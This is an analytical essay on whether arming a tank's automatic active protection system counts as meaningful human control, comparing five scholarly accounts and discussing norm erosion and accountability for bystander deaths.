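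A commander who arms the system at a particular corner because scouts have seen a missile team there clearly makes the choice in the first premise. If the commander instead arms it at the base gate and leaves it on, as Israeli crews normally do for a whole operation, the choice also covers streets that nobody in the vehicle has seen. If a standing order requires this, whoever wrote the order made the choice.

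*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) discusses a more exact test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen in those situations without the order. The outcome can be a probability. A commander who arms Trophy raises the chance of stopping each incoming rocket from zero to about 85 per cent, on the Israeli military's estimate, and therefore controls how well the tank is defended.

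Injuries to bystanders are different because the commander controls only the risk of them. The commander can rule out an injury from the interceptor by leaving the system off. Once the system is armed, it injures someone only if a rocket or a radar error sets it off while a person is close enough to be hurt. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that commanders must be confident that the real situation resembles the one they have in mind, and that this confidence falls as the battlefield becomes more cluttered. A commander who arms the system at the base gate may be picturing the town from a map.

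The second premise describes only what the system aims at. Its fragments hit whatever is in their path, and in 2013 a Trophy fired when there was no munition. Once engineers upgrade a system to fire at drones, the premise may be false, because a surveyor's camera drone is not a munition. But the premise does establish that the machine never selects a person to kill, and many objections to autonomous weapons are about machines doing that.

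The third premise does not account for the tank's movement. If fragments are dangerous out to 30 metres, the outer limit of Arena's danger zone, they threaten at most about 2,800 square metres at any moment. A tank that drives 20 kilometres with its system armed moves that zone across 1.2 square kilometres, over 400 times the area. The permission to fire also lasts much longer than the shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that circles for up to nine hours searching for enemy radars, because civilians may come into view after its launch. A long patrol can leave an APS armed for a comparable time. Unlike Harpy's operators, the tank's crew travel with their weapon and can switch it off when they see a crowd.

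The fourth premise is partly true. A commander can learn that the system fires at fast objects on course to hit the tank, and so can predict what kind of thing it will shoot at. But when and in which direction it fires depends on the attacker and the surroundings. Even with a simple rule, a reflection or a decoy can cause a shot the commander did not expect, and a commander who does not know the rate of false firings cannot judge how often this will happen.

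The argument that arming the system in advance counts as human control works well for a tank on an empty road, with its system armed for an hour against rockets. In a crowded street, the argument shows only that the commander chose to impose a risk without knowing who would bear it.

### The same tank under five accounts

Suppose a commander arms every sector of a tank's defence system at the base gate and leaves them armed for a four-hour patrol. The system fires at rockets and missiles but not at drones. The tank crosses open country for three hours, then drives through a town in the fourth, with infantry beside it and residents on the pavement.

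*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint SIPRI and Red Cross report by Boulanin, Peldán Carlsson and colleagues, proposes combining human supervision with limits on the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack, and on the environment in which an army uses it. Bode and Watts quote examples from the report, including fail-safe requirements, exclusion zones, physical barriers, and a way for the user to deactivate the weapon.

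On this tank the limit on targets is strict, but supervision is weak because the crew can stop only the next shot. The empty surroundings make up for this in open country, but in the town the infantry must keep out of a marked zone or the commander must put the side facing the pavement in standby. The scheme shows an army what to fix, but it does not settle how far a strict limit on targets can make up for weak supervision. Bode and Watts note that the report requires all three kinds of measure without weighing them against one another.

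Amoroso and Tamburrini think that how much human control a weapon needs depends on what it does, where it does it and how, so they reject any single standard for all weapons. In their view, human control has to do three things: stop a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, ensure that a court can hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes any decision affecting people's lives, bodies or property. By default, a person would choose every target. States could agree on exceptions, and for purely defensive weapons that fire at objects, a human supervisor with a veto might be enough.

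The tank's crew cannot veto a shot in progress, so the tank does not fit that exception. It belongs one level lower, where a machine attacks by itself within limits that people set when they activate it. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this incompatible with meaningful human control, unless the limits in space and time are so tight that each targeting decision is reliably traceable to a person. Arming the system for thirty seconds beside a house where a missile team is hiding might meet that condition, but keeping it armed throughout a four-hour patrol would not.

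Their hardest case is Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by its operator. They conclude that the missile, rather than the operator, then makes the targeting decision. The Royal Air Force found this mode incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan and asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. An armed defence system on a tank similarly selects targets within a small area that moves with the tank, although its targets are rockets and Brimstone's may have people inside.

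In a footnote to *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest a separate regime for defending occupied vehicles against sudden attacks, because a person may be unable to follow a split-second response. They propose a display that colours each incoming object according to how closely it resembles a known projectile, but nobody could use it in time against an RPG fired from across the street.

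Under such a regime, the tank would probably be acceptable in open country. It would not be acceptable in the town, because their sample rule for defensive weapons also requires a "sufficiently structured scenario", and their examples are deserts and the high seas, with no civilians present. If states adopted the default rule and forgot to list APS as an exception, crews would have to choose each target themselves, which would amount to switching the system off.

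**Informed decisions.** Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from the weapons that armies already use. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who campaign for limits on such weapons, had asked that commanders have full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting an attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have been unable to recall a projectile since someone first threw a rock in anger. They ask for less:

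- The people using the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about its use.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Design, testing and training make the weapon controllable.

Horowitz and Scharre say that humans control automatic defences, including those on vehicles, through the rules of engagement, the decision to activate the system and the ability to turn it off. They would therefore accept the tank's system in principle. But their second condition is hard to meet in the town, because a commander at the base gate may not know how far the fragments fly or who is on the pavement. They allow commanders to rely on other people, such as testers and scouts, but not to trust them blindly. They also fear that a malfunctioning weapon could attack many wrong targets, but an APS would soon run out of rounds.

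Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the standard of human control with one of human command. They argue that control assumes a supervisor who can watch and intervene, and that relying on one wastes the machine's speed and fails when an enemy jams the radio. They would have the commander state a purpose, limits and an acceptable risk, and leave the machine to work out the rest, as many Western armies do with junior officers.

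Their fictional example is an unmanned vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, the radio fails, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it later.

Arming an APS is similar in that the commander sets limits and leaves the rest to the machine. But Hepworth and colleagues require greater autonomy, since the machine must be able to interpret the commander's intent, plan and manage risk. An APS can do none of this. A commander can tell a soldier to protect the tank without endangering the families on the pavement, but a rule based on speed and path cannot include the instruction about the families. A commander who arms the system is setting a tool, and calling this "command" would hide how little the tool can take into account. Approval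 after the interceptor has fired would also come too late to protect bystanders.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) uses the same phrase for a different idea, based on the documents in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A commander would write an "advance control directive" for a machine that acts too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow. Automatic fire against an incoming missile is one of Devitt's examples.

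Before writing the directive, the commander would work through slowed-down simulations of fast engagements, with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators at hand. The directive would then describe the machine, its authorised places and missions, the risks the commander accepts, and who is responsible for what. For the tank, it might require the crew to put the pavement side in standby in a crowded street, rearm it if they see an attacker, and disarm the system after an unexplained shot.

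This approach suits an APS better than command by intent, because people do the slow thinking beforehand and the machine doesn't have to interpret anything. But the crew would have to carry out any instruction about bystanders, since the machine does not look for them. Devitt also concedes there is plenty of evidence that medical directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few people foresee the choices that arise. Conditions on a street also change quickly, so instructions set in advance for an APS could fail for the same reasons.

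| Account | Open country | Town | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on weapon, surroundings and supervision | Enough control | Too little | Standby on the side with people |
| Control that varies with the task | Acceptable under a special regime | Not acceptable | Arming for very short periods |
| Informed decisions | Enough control | Depends on what the commander knows | Figures on fragments and news of the street |
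| Command instead of control | Does not fit | Does not fit | A machine that can interpret orders |
| Directive written in advance | Enough, if the directive covers it | Only with specific rules for crowds | Rehearsal in a simulator |

In open country, the armed tank can count as under human control on every account except the proposal about command, which does not fit the tank at all. In the town, most of the objections concern what the commander knew and how long ago the commander made the decision. The case for human control would be much stronger under all four accounts if the commander stopped at the edge of the town, asked the infantry what was ahead and decided again, sector by sector, whether to arm the system.

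Adding drones to the target list would weaken the case for counting advance arming as human control, even in open country, because friendly drones also fly there. The crew would then have to do more under Amoroso and Tamburrini's reasoning. If the radar detects a slow drone a kilometre away, the crew have time to veto an interception, so the reason for a special regime no longer applies.

### Whether accepted defences have lowered the standard

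Most of these accounts treat automatic defences as a tolerable exception. Bode and Watts think the exception has already changed the norm, by which they mean a shared understanding of what is appropriate, whether or not it is written down. They argue that states have spent decades moving operators of air-defence systems from active control to passive supervision, and that this reduced role came to seem normal without public debate because few people objected. If diplomats now write "meaningful human control" into a treaty, states may take the phrase to mean what their operators already do, and later weapons will only have to meet that low standard.

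They base this on a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems and on five cases between 1988 and 2020 in which such systems shot down the wrong aircraft, including the Vincennes and Patriot incidents. They conclude that operators need to understand how the system chooses its targets, understand the situation and be able to scrutinise its decision, and should also be able to abort the attack. A tank crew can learn how the system chooses targets and can partly understand the situation, but can never scrutinise the decision or abort the attack during an interception. By this standard, the tank's defence system is not under meaningful human control even in open country.

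Horowitz and Scharre's primer is a good example of the reasoning that Bode and Watts fear. It says that automatic defences have existed for decades without raising significant questions about whether they are legal or appropriate, and it rejects any definition of control that would exclude such weapons. This is sensible advice for negotiators who want states to sign, but it is poor evidence that the crews of these weapons have enough control, because the definition was chosen to count the weapons as controlled.

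The usual reply is that short-range defence against missiles is a special case. Bode and Watts report two reasons that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gives for not treating systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, as a problem:

- They work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, and aim at munitions and not at people.
- A person can still override them.

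Both reasons apply better to a gun on a warship than to a tank. The sea around a ship is usually empty, while a tank may have soldiers and residents within a few metres, and its crew can override only the next shot. A better reason to treat the tank as a special case is that its crew do not choose when the rocket comes and have no slower way to stop it. An army planning an attack can usually take time to check the target, so accepting automatic defence does not justify automatic attack.

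As weapons get faster, armies can still apply that reason more widely by calling more decisions urgent. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that keeping a supervisor does not prevent faster offensive weapons, and that the supervisors of those weapons would have only the illusion of control.

The evidence so far is inconclusive. Bode and Watts's case studies are all of failures, so they show how supervision breaks down but not how often. They also cannot show that air defence caused states to accept less control elsewhere. The history of the Brimstone missile suggests that states kept control elsewhere, since the Royal Air Force asked in 2007 for a human to choose the missile's targets, almost thirty years after the US Navy had accepted Phalanx. Buyers of South Korea's sentry gun also wanted a person to give the command to fire, and the American exemption for defensive weapons does not cover those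 that select people as targets.

The legal reviews and procurement papers in which armies justify new weapons would be better evidence. If they cite air defence as a reason to let an offensive weapon choose its own targets, Bode and Watts are right about the precedent. If reviewers instead keep asking whether the target is a munition and whether a person had time to decide, they are still treating defence against munitions as a special case.

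Drones offer a more practical test, because a radar that detects one early can give the commander half a minute to decide. If armies let crews use that time and keep automatic fire for drones that appear late, they are treating speed as the reason for allowing automatic fire. If they leave the system automatic at every distance because crews are used to it, the standard for human control has weakened in the way Bode and Watts describe.

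### Who answers for a bystander's death

Suppose a fighter in the town fires an RPG at the tank, the system intercepts it, and a fragment of the interceptor kills a resident on the pavement. The fighter may bear much of the blame for choosing to attack there, but the resident's family can also ask who brought an automatic weapon into their street and left it armed.

Such a death is not necessarily a crime, because the law of war permits some harm to civilians, whether a machine or a soldier fires. If everyone involved acted lawfully and with care, the fact that no one is guilty does not show that the law has failed.

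Suppose instead that there was no rocket, and the system fired into a crowd because of a false track. A soldier who knowingly fired into a crowd would be a criminal. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain how a machine could do the same without anyone being guilty, since a criminal conviction requires intent or knowledge. The commander followed the rule for arming, the superior relied on the tests, and the designers could not test every street. Each can argue that their role was limited and that the error was hard to foresee. Critics of autonomous weapons call this the accountability gap.

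Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. That is true of the tank, but it does not tell a court who in the chain was at fault. The answer depends on what each person knew and could have changed:

| What investigators find | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The commander saw the crowd, knew the danger, had no reason to expect an attack and left that side armed | The commander |
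| A superior knew how far the fragments fly but ordered every sector armed for the whole patrol | The superior |
| The manufacturer knew that certain reflections could trigger a shot and hid it from the army | The manufacturer and the people who hid it |
| The army skipped necessary tests or the legal review | The state and the officials who approved the system |
| Everyone took reasonable care | Nobody is guilty, but the state can compensate the family |

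The superior officer who sets the rule can often foresee more than the commander who follows it. If each patrol with the system armed has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a bystander, a commander who goes on 100 patrols has about a 1 per cent chance of being involved in such a death, and can reasonably regard it as remote. If the same rule governs 200 tanks that each make 100 patrols, the army should expect two deaths, and the chance of at least one is 86 per cent. The officer who sets the rule is in effect accepting those deaths, and should be able to explain why the protection is worth them.

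Some scholars propose that the state pay for all damage its autonomous weapons do to civilians, whoever was at fault. This would help victims' families, who would not have to prove what happened inside a classified computer. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that payment cannot replace criminal trials, because it repairs harm but does not declare that a person did wrong, as punishment does. Both points are right, and a state could pay at once while investigators look for a culprit. Payment should not end the investigation, or an army could treat compensation for civilian deaths as a routine expense.

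The people responsible for a failure are not always the ones blamed for it. The commander armed the system, was in the street and can be identified by reporters, while the person who chose the firing threshold may have left the company years ago. Devitt uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. The nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after the second shoot-down was in much the same position.

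Under Devitt's conditions, people are morally responsible for a decision only if they were free to make it, knew enough and could reasonably foresee its consequences. A commander whose orders forbade putting the system on standby was not free to do so, and one whom the army never told how far the fragments fly did not know enough. Neither should be blamed for the death merely because they switched the system on, but a commander who was free and well informed cannot escape responsibility by blaming the computer.

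Investigators need records to make these distinctions. Devitt's directive would state who is responsible for what before the patrol begins. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite a proposal that states keep a record of each engagement and hand it to a treaty organisation if others suspect illegal use. For an APS, the record would need to include who armed each sector, when and on whose order, and what the radar tracked before the shot. If it showed that the tank had a single switch and that a standing order required it to stay on, investigators would have to look beyond the commander to whoever bought the tank and whoever wrote the order.
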